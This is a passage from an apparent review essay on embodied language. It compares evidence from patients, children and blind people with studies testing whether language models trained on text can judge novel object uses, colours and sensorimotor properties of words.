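The same patients did well with verbs. In one test they had to choose whether "typing" or "stirring" goes with "writing", and only one of the 20 scored below the normal range. Two scored slightly below normal when naming actions in pictures, and one did poorly on a grammar task with verbs. The contrast suggests that imagining a movement depends on the motor cortex in a way that understanding a verb does not. But the tumours had not destroyed the motor areas, which in most of the patients still responded during movement. The tests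 also recorded only whether answers were correct, so they would have missed patients who understood the verbs slowly.

Research on Parkinson's disease, which makes movement slow and difficult, supports simulation theories better. In 2008 Boulenger and colleagues flashed a word too briefly for people to notice it and then showed the same word again, which normally makes it easier to recognise. Patients who had not taken their medication showed this benefit for nouns but almost none for action verbs. The benefit for verbs returned when they took levodopa. This effect is more specific than general mental decline would produce. But Parkinson's disease affects much more than the motor cortex, and the task measured a small change in speed in patients who still knew what the verbs meant.

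Motor neurone disease gradually destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. In 2001 Bak and colleagues described patients with both this disease and dementia who had more trouble with verbs than with nouns. But their brains, examined after death, had damage in Broca's area, which is important for language in general. Their trouble with verbs may therefore have come from damage to language areas rather than from the loss of movement.

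People with apraxia have trouble making skilled movements even though their muscles are strong enough. Some can no longer show how to use a hammer but can still name it and say what it is for. Mahon and Caramazza consider such cases important evidence for their account. If knowing what a hammer is consisted of simulating its use, these patients should have lost the concept along with the skill.

### Taking part without being necessary

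Motor areas could take part in understanding "kick" without being necessary for it, just as a child who counts on her fingers may still be able to add without them. The apraxia cases and the tumour study are evidence against the version of the strong thesis in which people must use their motor system to understand action words. They are weaker evidence against Barsalou's version, because his simulator for "kick" also contains records of seeing and hearing kicks, which someone with a damaged motor cortex could use. This reply protects the theory but makes it much harder to test, since hardly any patient loses every kind of experience of kicking.

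The weak thesis remains possible, but many of the results offered in its favour fit Mahon and Caramazza's account equally well. Only a change in understanding could distinguish the two, and reports of such changes come mainly from small stimulation studies and from patients with widespread disease. Körner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that simulation has some function in understanding, though they don't endorse a particular theory. They rely on a wide range of behavioural findings, and their paper grew out of a conference on embodied language, so it probably represents the more sympathetic end of the field. Friedrich and colleagues report that hybrid theories tend to predict that people's use of sensory and abstract formats depends on the task. This fits the imaging results well, but a hybrid theory needs to specify in advance which tasks require which format.

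Movement might also matter more for learning a word than for understanding it later. *Embodied language and early motor restriction* (Kadieva, Blagoveshchensky and colleagues, 2026) reviews the researchers' own studies of children with limited use of one or both arms since birth, because of a nerve injury during delivery or a condition that stiffens the joints. The researchers recorded the brain's automatic response to an unexpected word in a repeated series. This response was late and weak for hand verbs but normal for leg verbs and invented words. The children also named fewer actions and were worse at connecting actions with objects, such as switching with a light bulb, although their general vocabulary and grammar were similar to other children's.

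A simulation theory would predict the difference between hand and leg verbs, and a general delay in language would not explain it. But the children also had trouble naming animals and objects, and their memory was poorer. Kadieva and colleagues acknowledge that long hospital stays and less contact with other children could have contributed. A child who rarely handles objects also hears adults describe her doing so less often, so she misses some of the language as well as the movement.

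## Whether text statistics predict new uses of objects

If understanding words for objects depends on having a body, a program without one should make mistakes that people do not. Familiar uses are a poor test of this. As Kennington notes, language models learn what objects are for mostly because texts mention it, and people write a great deal about sitting on chairs and reading newspapers. A new use is a better test because there may be no text that describes it.

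### Towels, shirts and glasses

Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios with three endings each. The first ending uses the usual object for the task, the second uses an unusual object that would work, and the third uses an object that would not work. In one scenario, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with a towel, his shirt or his glasses. In another, Mike is walking into a freezing wind and covers his face with a ski mask, a newspaper or a matchbook.

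They chose the objects so that latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compares words by the texts they occur in, could not separate the second from the third. The average cosine between the object and a key word in the sentence, such as "newspaper" and "face", was 0.06 for both, compared with 0.25 for the usual object. If people rated the second and third endings differently, they had to be using something that these cosines do not measure.

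In the first experiment, 24 students rated how much sense each ending made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). Objects like matchbooks might have seemed odd in any scenario, so the second experiment, with 40 students and 17 new scenarios, used every object in both a sensible and a less sensible ending. For example, Kate gets down on her hands and knees to scrape beer stains off a floor tile or, less plausibly, off a ceiling tile. When she reaches up with a broom to remove gum, the ceiling tile is the sensible object.

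The third experiment tested 42 students on nouns used as verbs. In one story, Lori's new table has one short leg, and she notices a pile of hardcover books in the corner. The story ends with "She booked the leg." In another version, Lori is late for class and cannot find her textbook. She bangs her leg on a chair as she rushes towards a pile of books, and the story ends with the same sentence. Some of the verbs, such as "book", already had another meaning, while others, such as "magazine", were new as verbs.

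| Experiment | Action would work | Action would not work |
|---|---|---|
| 1: unusual objects | 4.32 | 1.31 |
| 2: same objects in both roles | 5.34 | 2.25 |
| 3: existing verbs with a new meaning | 3.78 | 2.29 |
| 3: new verbs | 4.12 | 2.06 |

The figures for the first two experiments come from students who rated how much sense a sentence made before rating how easily they could imagine the scene. The usual objects in the first experiment scored 6.10. In the third experiment, 96% of paraphrases gave the intended meaning when the action would work. When it would not work, the share was 13% for existing verbs and about a third for new verbs.

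People clearly use information that LSA's cosines lack, but this does not show the information is missing from text. Glenberg and Robertson chose the objects to make the cosines equal, so LSA was bound to fail on them. One of their own examples suggests that the measure misses much more than affordances, the actions that objects make possible. A sentence about classical conditioning had a cosine of 0.36 with "The procedure is based on pairing two types of stimuli" and 0.38 with the same sentence ending in "two types of Pavlov", which people can reject without relying on bodily experience.

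In the first experiment, ratings of how much sense a sentence made and how easy it was to imagine correlated at 0.90 to 0.96. Glenberg and Robertson took this as support for their indexical hypothesis, in which readers work out whether the actions in a sentence fit together. But a reader might also find a scene easy to imagine because she has already judged that it makes sense.

### The argument that ungrounded models must fail

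Glenberg and Robertson expected others to defend LSA by improving it, so they also argued that no system of ungrounded symbols could pass such a test. Suppose a system has no stored fact about covering faces with newspapers. They considered four ways in which it might work out that a newspaper would do and a matchbook would not:

1. It could put the symbols side by side. This achieves nothing, because the shape of a symbol has no connection with the shape of the object.
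2. It could store detailed codes for each object's shape and use them to generate an image. The image would then do the real work, and codes that determine an image are not arbitrary.
3. It could reason from stored facts. With enough facts it could connect almost anything: a matchbook is cardboard, cardboard can become newsprint, and newsprint can cover a face.
4. It could give each fact a weight. But weights that suit ordinary cases can mislead in new ones. Breaking a pencil ruins it and piercing a tennis ball ruins the ball, yet half a pencil pushed through a tennis ball makes a usable spinner for a board game.

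The last two points describe real difficulties for reasoning programs, but they don't prove that every such system must fail. The fourth assumes that the weights cannot adapt to the situation, but a transformer recalculates a word's vector for each passage. The second contains an important concession, because a vector that carries information about an object's shape or stiffness is not an arbitrary symbol by Glenberg and Robertson's own standard. They denied that computing vectors from text was enough to save LSA, but experiments are needed to determine whether text can supply such information.

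### GPT-3 and surprisal

In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the first experiment with the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. GPT-3 was about 500 times the size of either of the others and was trained on far more text.

Their main measure was surprisal, which is higher the less probable a model considers a word:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

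Suppose a model has processed the sentence about Erik's wet feet and the words "He used his". If it gives "towel" a probability of 1/4, "shirt" 1/64 and "glasses" 1/1,024, their surprisals are 2, 6 and 10 bits. Each additional bit means the word is half as probable. If the model has learned from text that shirts can dry feet but glasses cannot, it should give "glasses" a higher surprisal than "shirt".

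Jones and colleagues hid the object's name from BERT and RoBERTa and measured its surprisal given the rest of the passage. GPT-3 predicts each word only from the words before it, so it cannot use "to dry his feet" when predicting the object. For GPT-3, they measured surprisal both for the object's name alone and as an average over the name and the words after it.

Neither BERT nor RoBERTa showed a reliable difference between objects that would work and objects that would not. GPT-3 showed one on both measures (p = 0.003 and p = 0.010). With only 18 scenarios, a small effect in BERT or RoBERTa could have gone undetected.

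Jones and colleagues also collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw only one version of each scenario. Whether the object would work explained 34% of the variation in these ratings. GPT-3's surprisal for the object explained 13% and did not fully account for the effect of whether the object would work. The workshop report *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) describes all three models as struggling, which understates GPT-3's result.

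The students judged whether a sentence made sense, but nobody asked GPT-3 to do so, so the gap between 13% and 34% doesn't measure how much GPT-3 failed to learn. A sensible sentence can still be improbable, for instance because Erik could have dried his feet with many other things. Jones and colleagues also caution that the gap may come from the models' lack of innate concepts, deliberate reasoning or somewhere to keep intermediate results, rather than their lack of a body.

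An earlier study suggests that perceptual information would help. In 2012, Johns and a different Jones added people's ratings of perceptual properties to text-based vectors and tested the combined vectors on the same scenarios. The verb was then most similar to the usual objects, less similar to unusual objects that would work, and least similar to objects that would not, the same order as in the human ratings of the scenarios.

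### Sweeping the floor with a wig

Later language models can answer questions directly, so researchers no longer have to infer the models' judgements from surprisal. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new problems in which the usual tool is missing. One is to sweep the floor without a broom, using a bucket, laundry detergent, a wig or a vase. The best choice is the wig, because its hair can work like bristles, but someone who went by association alone would choose the bucket or the detergent, which are associated with cleaning.

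Gjerde and colleagues adapted the design from a 2023 study by Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik. In one task from that study, people and models had to choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. Adults chose correctly 95.7% of the time, children 85.2% and GPT-4 75.9%. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. Gjerde and colleagues point out that the children trailed the adults by more than GPT-4 trailed the children.

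In their own larger experiment, Gjerde and colleagues tested 296 people and four models. Some participants had four options, some had nine, and some saw pictures of the four options instead of words. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Four options | Nine options | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, assessing each option first | 86.0 | not tested | 83.0 |
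| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessing each option first | 81.0 | not tested | 59.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | not tested |

Guessing would score 25% with four options and 11% with nine. When GPT-4o assessed each option first, its score with four options did not differ significantly from people's.

The models differed in their written answers. GPT-3.5 often stated the relevant property but did not apply it to the new task. For example, it wrote that a swimming cap keeps water out, but did not conclude that an upturned cap would keep water in. In an earlier experiment with the same problems, GPT-3.5 never chose the wig in ten attempts, while GPT-4o chose it every time.

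Both GPT models did very badly at choosing a tool to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. 80% of people chose a ruler, but the models usually chose a peeler and rejected the ruler because it is not sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without handling such things, it may be hard to learn that a thin, hard edge will go through soft food. That is possible, but one failure is weak evidence for it, especially since the same fact could be learned from a sentence in a cookery book.

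GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from images as well as text, so their scores do not show that text alone is enough. GPT-3's result is a better test of text alone, but it is much less impressive.

### Hiding the object's name

If a test names a knife, a model can repeat the learned fact that knives cut. To prevent this, *AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides the object and turns the test into a guessing game. The player gets a list of eight things the object might be able to do, such as pierce something or conduct heat, and only one of them is right. The player can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, and loses after one wrong guess. A language model checks that the questions keep to these properties and answers them from a description of the object.

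Five people played 30% of the 1,009 games and won 64.2% of those. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 45.9%, and GPT-5 won 35.5%. Asking the same 20 questions in every game won 24.8%. When told the name of the object and asked what it could do, the models answered 54.6% to 75.6% of questions correctly.

The contrast suggests that models rely heavily on learned information about named objects. But the hidden version also requires good questions, and the models' questions did little to narrow the choice after about the fifth. A player who knows a lot about materials and shapes could still lose by asking poor questions. Most of the winning answers are also ordinary uses, so the task tests reasoning from properties more than inventing new uses.

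Jiang and colleagues gave four models the transcripts of games the models had won and asked them to name the object. The models failed about 90% of the time or more, so they had probably not won by identifying the object and recalling its uses.

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, tested unusual uses with about 14,000 problems, such as opening a sealed box with the tip of a key. A model has to choose both the right object and the right part of it. On average, ten models chose the expected object 51% of the time, but chose both the expected object and the expected part only 19% of the time. Qwen3-32B, which had learned only from text, did best at choosing both, at 26%.

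These scores are hard to interpret because the main results include no human players, and GPT-5.2 generated both the problems and the expected answers. When GPT-5.2 took the test itself, it gave the expected object and part only 18% of the time. It may be much easier to write a problem around a known use than to work out the use from the problem. Many of the problems may also have other good answers, even though the researchers used a language model to filter out ambiguous ones.

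Tests with pictures give similar results. In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), the best model without special training chose the expected object and part 24% of the time. Training on other problems of the same type raised a small model's score from 15.6% to 41.7%, without any experience of handling objects. On *PhysToolBench* (2025), which tests understanding of tools from images, five people scored between 88% and 93% and GPT-5 scored 62%. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores may well understate what current models can do.

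### What the successes refute

Glenberg and Robertson claimed in 2000 that no theory with ungrounded symbols could tell the newspaper from the matchbook. GPT-3 gave unworkable objects a reliably higher surprisal, which contradicts this claim if its vectors count as ungrounded symbols. If they do not count, because they carry information about what objects are like, the claim never applied to GPT-3. Either way, the claim gives no reason to think that models trained on text must fail at this task.

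Defenders of the original claim can still say that passing the test is not understanding. Glenberg and Cameron Jones argued this in *It takes a body to understand the world*, a 2023 article for The Conversation. They wrote that GPT-3 cannot determine affordances and can only "fake" them if its training text included something similar. This differs from the 2000 claim, which predicted failure on the test. The newer claim makes a prediction only if someone specifies in advance how similar the training text has to be.

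### Answers in the training text

A model can also pass a test because its training text included the test, a problem known as data contamination. Jones and colleagues thought it unlikely that GPT-3's training text included the particular uses in the 18 scenarios. However, Glenberg and Robertson had put all their materials on a public website in 2000, and GPT-3 was trained largely on web pages.

The presence of the experiment's materials in GPT-3's training data would probably not explain its result. The materials contained the workable and unworkable versions side by side, so memorising them should have made both more probable. Training on a discussion of the experiment that identified which version made sense could more easily explain the result.

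Gjerde and colleagues avoided exact copies by writing new problems, but the training text may still contain similar uses. Taking a hot cake out of the oven with a beach towel, for example, is much like doing it with a kitchen towel. They acknowledge that the training text probably includes the general pattern of putting familiar objects to unfamiliar uses. A high score from a later model would be less convincing, because they published their problems and the model may have been trained on them.

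Some reliance on similar cases doesn't count against a model, though, because people also work out new uses from ones they know. The students in 2000 had presumably seen newspapers keep off rain or sun. The wig example is stronger evidence than the towel example because the obvious associations favor the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 had also learned from a vast amount of text, yet it never chose the wig, so GPT-4o did more than pick the object most often mentioned with cleaning.

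### Choosing an object and using it

Gjerde and colleagues acknowledge that writing accurately about an object is not the same as being able to interact with it. Someone sweeping with a wig has to hold it so the hair reaches the floor, press hard enough to move the dust and change her grip if the wig folds up, but she needs none of these skills to answer a multiple-choice question about it correctly.

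The people in these experiments also only read and answered. When a student rates the newspaper as sensible, researchers assume she could hold it against her face, because they know what people can do. Researchers have no such knowledge about a language model. The tests therefore compare people and models fairly on judging uses, but provide no evidence about whether a model could control a hand.

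These results also don't show that people make these judgements by simulating the action. In Gjerde and colleagues' first experiment, 65% of participants said they had visualised the solution, 23% said they had reasoned about the objects' properties and 12% said they had relied on intuition. Such reports are not a reliable guide to how people reach an answer, but they suggest that people use more than one method.

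## What words alone can teach about colour, smell and movement

Sighted people learn about objects by looking at them, handling them and reading about them, so it is hard to tell how much of their knowledge comes from language. Colour helps to separate these sources because nobody can hear or feel it. People born blind can learn about colour only from what others say and write, or by working it out from other things they know.

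Blind people know a good deal more about colour than Locke expected. He thought that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow could repeat the statement but might take "yellow" to be the flower's texture. Landau and Gleitman described a blind four-year-old called Kelli who understood that only physical things have colours and that only eyes can detect them. Blind adults know that red and orange are similar and that both differ from blue and green. Many also associate red with heat and blue with cold, as Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) report in *Learning about color from language*. People who lost their sight early think of red as heavier than yellow, though Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found this tendency weaker than in sighted people.

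### Sorting animals by appearance

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' counts. They also asked sighted people to describe their piles, and scored the piles as easier to describe when people used fewer different words and agreed on which ones to use.

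| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| One sighted person with the other sighted people | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| One blind person with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| One blind person with the other blind people | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Ease of description | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Sighted people sorted the animals by colour, putting the polar bear, sheep and swan in a white pile, the pig and flamingo in a pink pile, and so on. Blind people made no such groups, and they agreed with each other about colour barely more than they agreed with sighted people.

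On the other properties, the two groups agreed about broad divisions but differed on details. Both ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as larger than cows. Animals may also be an unusually hard subject. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) cites a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups.

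### Description or inference

Blind people could learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey". Kim and colleagues reasoned that if blind people learn this way, they should do best on whatever is easiest to describe. But they did worst on colour, which was the easiest to describe.

The researchers therefore favour the explanation that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. This works fairly well for shape and texture but badly for colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white and have little else in common.

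The mistakes fit this explanation. Half the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 30% thought the same of elephants. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inference gave a better answer than looking in the case of sharks, which have scales too fine to see easily. Most sighted people said that sharks have skin, while 55% of blind people said scales.

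However, people may not often mention a feature that is easy to describe. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for descriptions of the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the colour speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "grey elephant". Only a quarter of the colour descriptions gave the animal's typical colour. Blind people who relied on descriptions would therefore hear conflicting evidence and disagree about colour, as they did in the experiment.

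This is a good reply to the argument from colour. It explains the furry hippos less well, because people presumably don't say that hippos have fur. Ostarek and colleagues also point out that blind people have to learn which animals are birds, most likely from language, and conclude that description and inference are too closely connected for either to come first.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, proposed that inference might not be needed. They computed word vectors from text and found that similarities between the vectors for animals correlated with how people had sorted the animals, more strongly for shape than for colour. The vectors also reflected which animals are biologically related. In their *Reply to Lewis et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny agreed that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance, but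 noted that blind and sighted people's judgements matched each other more closely than either group's matched the vectors. The vectors also led to mistakes that no person made, such as implying that goldfish have feathers.

A later experiment gives better evidence for inference because it tested something that people rarely put into words. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours would help one object serve its purpose but would be useless or distracting on the other.

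Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them, by about the same amount. Their estimates correlated strongly with other people's ratings of how useful many colours would be (0.84 for the sighted and 0.82 for the blind). One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention, whereas a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful. Blind people can apply this kind of reasoning to objects they have never heard anyone describe, but they still need language to learn the facts it starts from, such as that children like bright colours.

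### Colour knowledge with and without sight

The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes evidence that the brains of blind and sighted people store any facts about colour that they share in only partly the same way. In sighted people, activity in the visual cortex reflected how similar colours are to one another, while in blind people, activity in language-related regions reflected this similarity.

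In 2020 Wang and colleagues compared brain activity in blind and sighted people as they thought about the colours of objects. Some regions carried information about these colours only in sighted people, while a region near the front of the left temporal lobe, behind the temple, carried it in both groups. They concluded that the brain has at least two forms of object knowledge, one from the senses and another from language and reasoning, and that sighted people have both. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* places knowledge without sensory content in much the same part of the brain. For a blind person this includes "rainbow" as well as "freedom", since they can perceive neither.

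Knowledge of colour from language and from sight seem to be connected. The 2025 paper *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system* states its conclusion in its title and uses colour as its main example. But Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) found in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* that monkeys also store the colours of objects, so language cannot be a requirement in every species.

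These findings are hard to reconcile with the strong thesis that simulation is the meaning of a word. People born blind have no visual records from which to simulate yellow, yet they can use "yellow" in conversation and reason about what is likely to be yellow. A defender of the thesis could argue that their concept of yellow differs from that of sighted people, and the sorting experiment gives this some support, but it is much harder to argue that they have no concept of yellow. The results fit the weak thesis that simulation is one of several contributions to meaning.

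### What people leave unsaid

A text-only model faces the problem Ostarek and colleagues found in the subtitles, which is usually called reporting bias. People rarely mention what their listeners already know or can see, so a description can be much more or less common in text than the thing itself is in the world.

How often text mentions a colour can differ greatly from how common that colour is. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 bananas are yellow and 500 are green. People mention the colour of only one yellow banana in 1,000, because there is seldom any reason to, but they mention the colour of one green banana in 20, because it is not ready to eat. The text will then mention about 10 yellow bananas and 25 green ones. A program that only counted these mentions would get the wrong answer, that bananas are usually green. Hauptman and colleagues report that some smaller language models make this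 mistake and that people born blind do not.

Large models mostly avoid the errors that reporting bias can cause, and GPT-4 correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. Reporting bias affects direct descriptions more than indirect evidence. A writer who calls a dress "banana yellow" or says that the bananas have "finally turned yellow" reveals the normal colour without setting out to describe a banana. A model trained on enough text can give such clues more weight than a count of adjectives would. Blind people learn about colour from far less language. By the age of 20, a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words, which Xie and Alanwar put at three to five orders of magnitude less than a large language model's training text. This makes it more likely that people rely on inference, while a model may be able to rely on the number of examples.

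### The layout of colour words

Knowing that lemons are yellow is different from knowing how yellow relates to other colours. Researchers can test the second kind of knowledge by comparing a model's vectors for colour words with a perceptual colour space, which is a map of colours arranged so that the distance between two of them matches how different they look to people. They measure the distance between each pair of colours on the map and between the corresponding pair of word vectors, then check whether the two sets of distances come in the same order. Here are invented figures for three pairs:

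| Pair | Distance in colour space | Distance between word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 40 | 0.2 |
| orange and green | 80 | 0.5 |
| red and green | 110 | 0.4 |

The colour distances rank 1, 2 and 3, and the vector distances rank 1, 3 and 2. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, summarises the agreement, where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

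A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The units do not matter, so the same method can compare a model with brain scans or with piles of cards.

In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models with colour space in this way and found that the models had recovered part of its structure, such as red being more similar to orange than to green. Since then, researchers have looked at how models divide colours among names. Human languages tend to have colour vocabularies close to the best possible compromise between having few words and being precise. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found that language models' colour terms are close to the same compromise. They also cite evidence that models' vectors preserve the boundaries of human categories but lose fine distinctions that people keep.

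*Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026) examines how strongly people associate concepts with particular colours, not just colour names. GPT-4's ratings of these associations correlated strongly with human ratings. But the paper treats GPT-4 as a model that has learned from both language and vision, so this result does not show that text alone would have been enough.

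A correct layout is an achievement for a text-only model, since the spellings of "red" and "orange" give no clue that the colours are neighbours. But the layout consists entirely of relations, and as with the renamed predicates, relations alone do not determine which of two lights is the red one.

### Ratings for thousands of words

Most of what people know through their senses has no equivalent of colour space, so researchers use sensorimotor norms, which are average human ratings of how strongly a word's meaning is experienced through each sense and each part of the body. The largest set, the Lancaster norms, covers 39,707 English words rated by 3,500 people. They rated from 0 to 5 how much they experience each thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. They did the same for actions of the hand or arm, the foot or leg, the mouth or throat, the torso,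 and the rest of the head. "Flower", for example, should score high for sight and smell and low for the torso.

The Glasgow norms contain ratings of 5,553 words from 829 people, mostly for properties other than sensory or motor experience. These include how pleasant a word's meaning is (valence), how exciting it is (arousal), how much control it makes people feel they have (dominance), how large the thing is, and how strongly people associate it with men or women. The norms also include ratings of how concrete a word is and how easy its meaning is to imagine.

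Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used both sets of norms to compare people with four language models. They classed GPT-3.5 and PaLM as text-only models, and GPT-4 and Gemini as also trained on images. The sensory and motor comparisons used the 4,442 words that appear in both sets. Each model rated the words four times, following nearly the same instructions as the human participants. The one change was to ask how much "human beings" experience something, because questions about the model's own experience produced replies that it had no body.

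The models did best on the Glasgow ratings. GPT-4's average ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand or arm. But people also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual raters and asked whether it agreed with them less than they agreed among themselves. The table shows on how many kinds of rating there was no evidence that a model fell short in this way:

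| | Non-sensorimotor (7) | Sensory (6) | Motor (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Another comparison used all the ratings in a domain at once. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score high for smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are also counted. The researchers represented each word as a vector of its ratings, measured the distance between every pair of words, and correlated each model's distances with each person's. For the two OpenAI models, the match was only slightly worse for the senses than for the Glasgow ratings (0.13 standard deviations) but much worse for movement (1.87). For the two Google models, it was much worse for both, with no reliable difference between the senses and movement. The steady decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor ratings, Xu and colleagues' main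 finding, is therefore clearer in the OpenAI models.

Models may do worse on movement partly because people agree less about movement than about the senses. Trott and Bergen (2026) collected new ratings of both kinds in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, and the average correlation between one rater and the rest was 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for actions. Low agreement limits how closely any model can match human ratings, which could have lowered the models' results in the comparison of distances. It does not explain the results in the table, where the standard was human agreement on the same kind of rating and three of the four models scored below it on every kind of movement.

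Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The first suggestion is plausible, since someone who writes that she kicked a ball has no reason to add that her torso turned and her arms swung out for balance. They support the second by citing evidence that damage to the motor cortex impairs understanding of action words, but the tumour patients Argiris and colleagues tested mostly understood such words normally.

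### Whether images made the difference

Xu and colleagues also tested whether learning from images had helped the models. They first correlated each kind of rating with ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a word's meaning is to imagine and 0.62 for concreteness, but almost zero for taste and the torso. They then calculated how much closer GPT-4's ratings were to people's than GPT-3.5's were. The improvement was greatest on the kinds of rating most closely related to sight, and the strength of that relation explained 70% of the variation in improvement. It explained 26% of the variation in improvement from PaLM to Gemini.

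This is what one would expect if images helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and some details don't fit that explanation. In the comparison with individual raters, GPT-3.5 trailed people on taste by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05, although ratings for taste are almost unrelated to ratings for sight. Gemini had also learned from images, yet it fell short of people on all six senses, including sight. Xu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take as support for their conclusion. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so the result may equally suggest that a better model can perform this well without images.

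The same uncertainty affects the experiment on how many colours objects have. Hauptman and colleagues used GPT-4 as an example of a model "trained exclusively on text", but Xu and colleagues say that it had also learned from images. The version that Hauptman and colleagues used may have accepted only text, but it could still have learned from images during training. Its estimates agreed moderately with those of both groups of people (0.50), although it gave a wildly high number of colours for scrapbooking tape. It also explained its answer about instruction manuals by referring to "most I've seen". It is impossible to tell whether its estimates came from text or from images.

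A fair test of what images contribute would compare two models alike in size, text and training method, only one of which also learned from images. The companies that make the largest models publish too little about them for outsiders to do this. Even models trained without images have usually had extra training on judgements of their answers by people who can see and smell. Xu and colleagues think this had little effect on their results, since such training normally keeps a model close to its earlier state.

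### Recovering ratings from word vectors

The four main models in that study are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. Some more recent work avoids the problem of unknown training data by going back to simple word vectors, which are definitely learned from text alone.

Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, took vectors from word2vec and two other programs for 34,110 words and phrases in the Lancaster norms. They trained a small neural network to predict the ratings for most of the words from their vectors, then tested it on words left out of the training. With the ratings scaled from 0 to 1, always guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.028. The network's error was about 0.016, and it beat the average on all 11 kinds of rating. The vectors therefore contain a fair amount of information about the senses and movement,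 even though the programs that produced them were given only text.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that text captures taste and smell well because the errors were lowest for these senses. This is probably a mistake. Most words have nothing to do with smell, so their smell ratings are close to zero and easy to guess. Suppose nine words out of ten have a smell rating of 0 and the tenth, "perfume", has 0.5. A program that gives every word the average of 0.05 has a mean squared error of only 0.0225, even though it gives "perfume" the same rating as "gravel". If half the words have a rating of 0.2 for sight and the other half 0.8, giving every word the average produces an error of 0.09.

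A rank correlation is a better measure here because it depends on whether the program puts the words in the right order. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers and predicted them from language in a similar way. The rank correlation averaged 0.62, but it was lower for taste and smell than for sight and hearing. There are also few smell words to learn from, since smell had the highest rating of the 11 dimensions for only 19 of the 3,000 words.

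Another weakness of ratings for single words is that most words have several meanings. A wooden table, for example, has a feel and a weight that a table of data lacks. Trott and Bergen collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each. They found that the older Lancaster ratings mainly reflected the more common meaning of each word. Adding the new ratings to a measure based on text statistics improved predictions of how closely related people think two uses of a word are. This suggests that people's judgements of meaning draw on something that the text measure does not capture. GPT-4's ratings of the words in context agreed reasonably well with people's.

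### Training a model on human ratings

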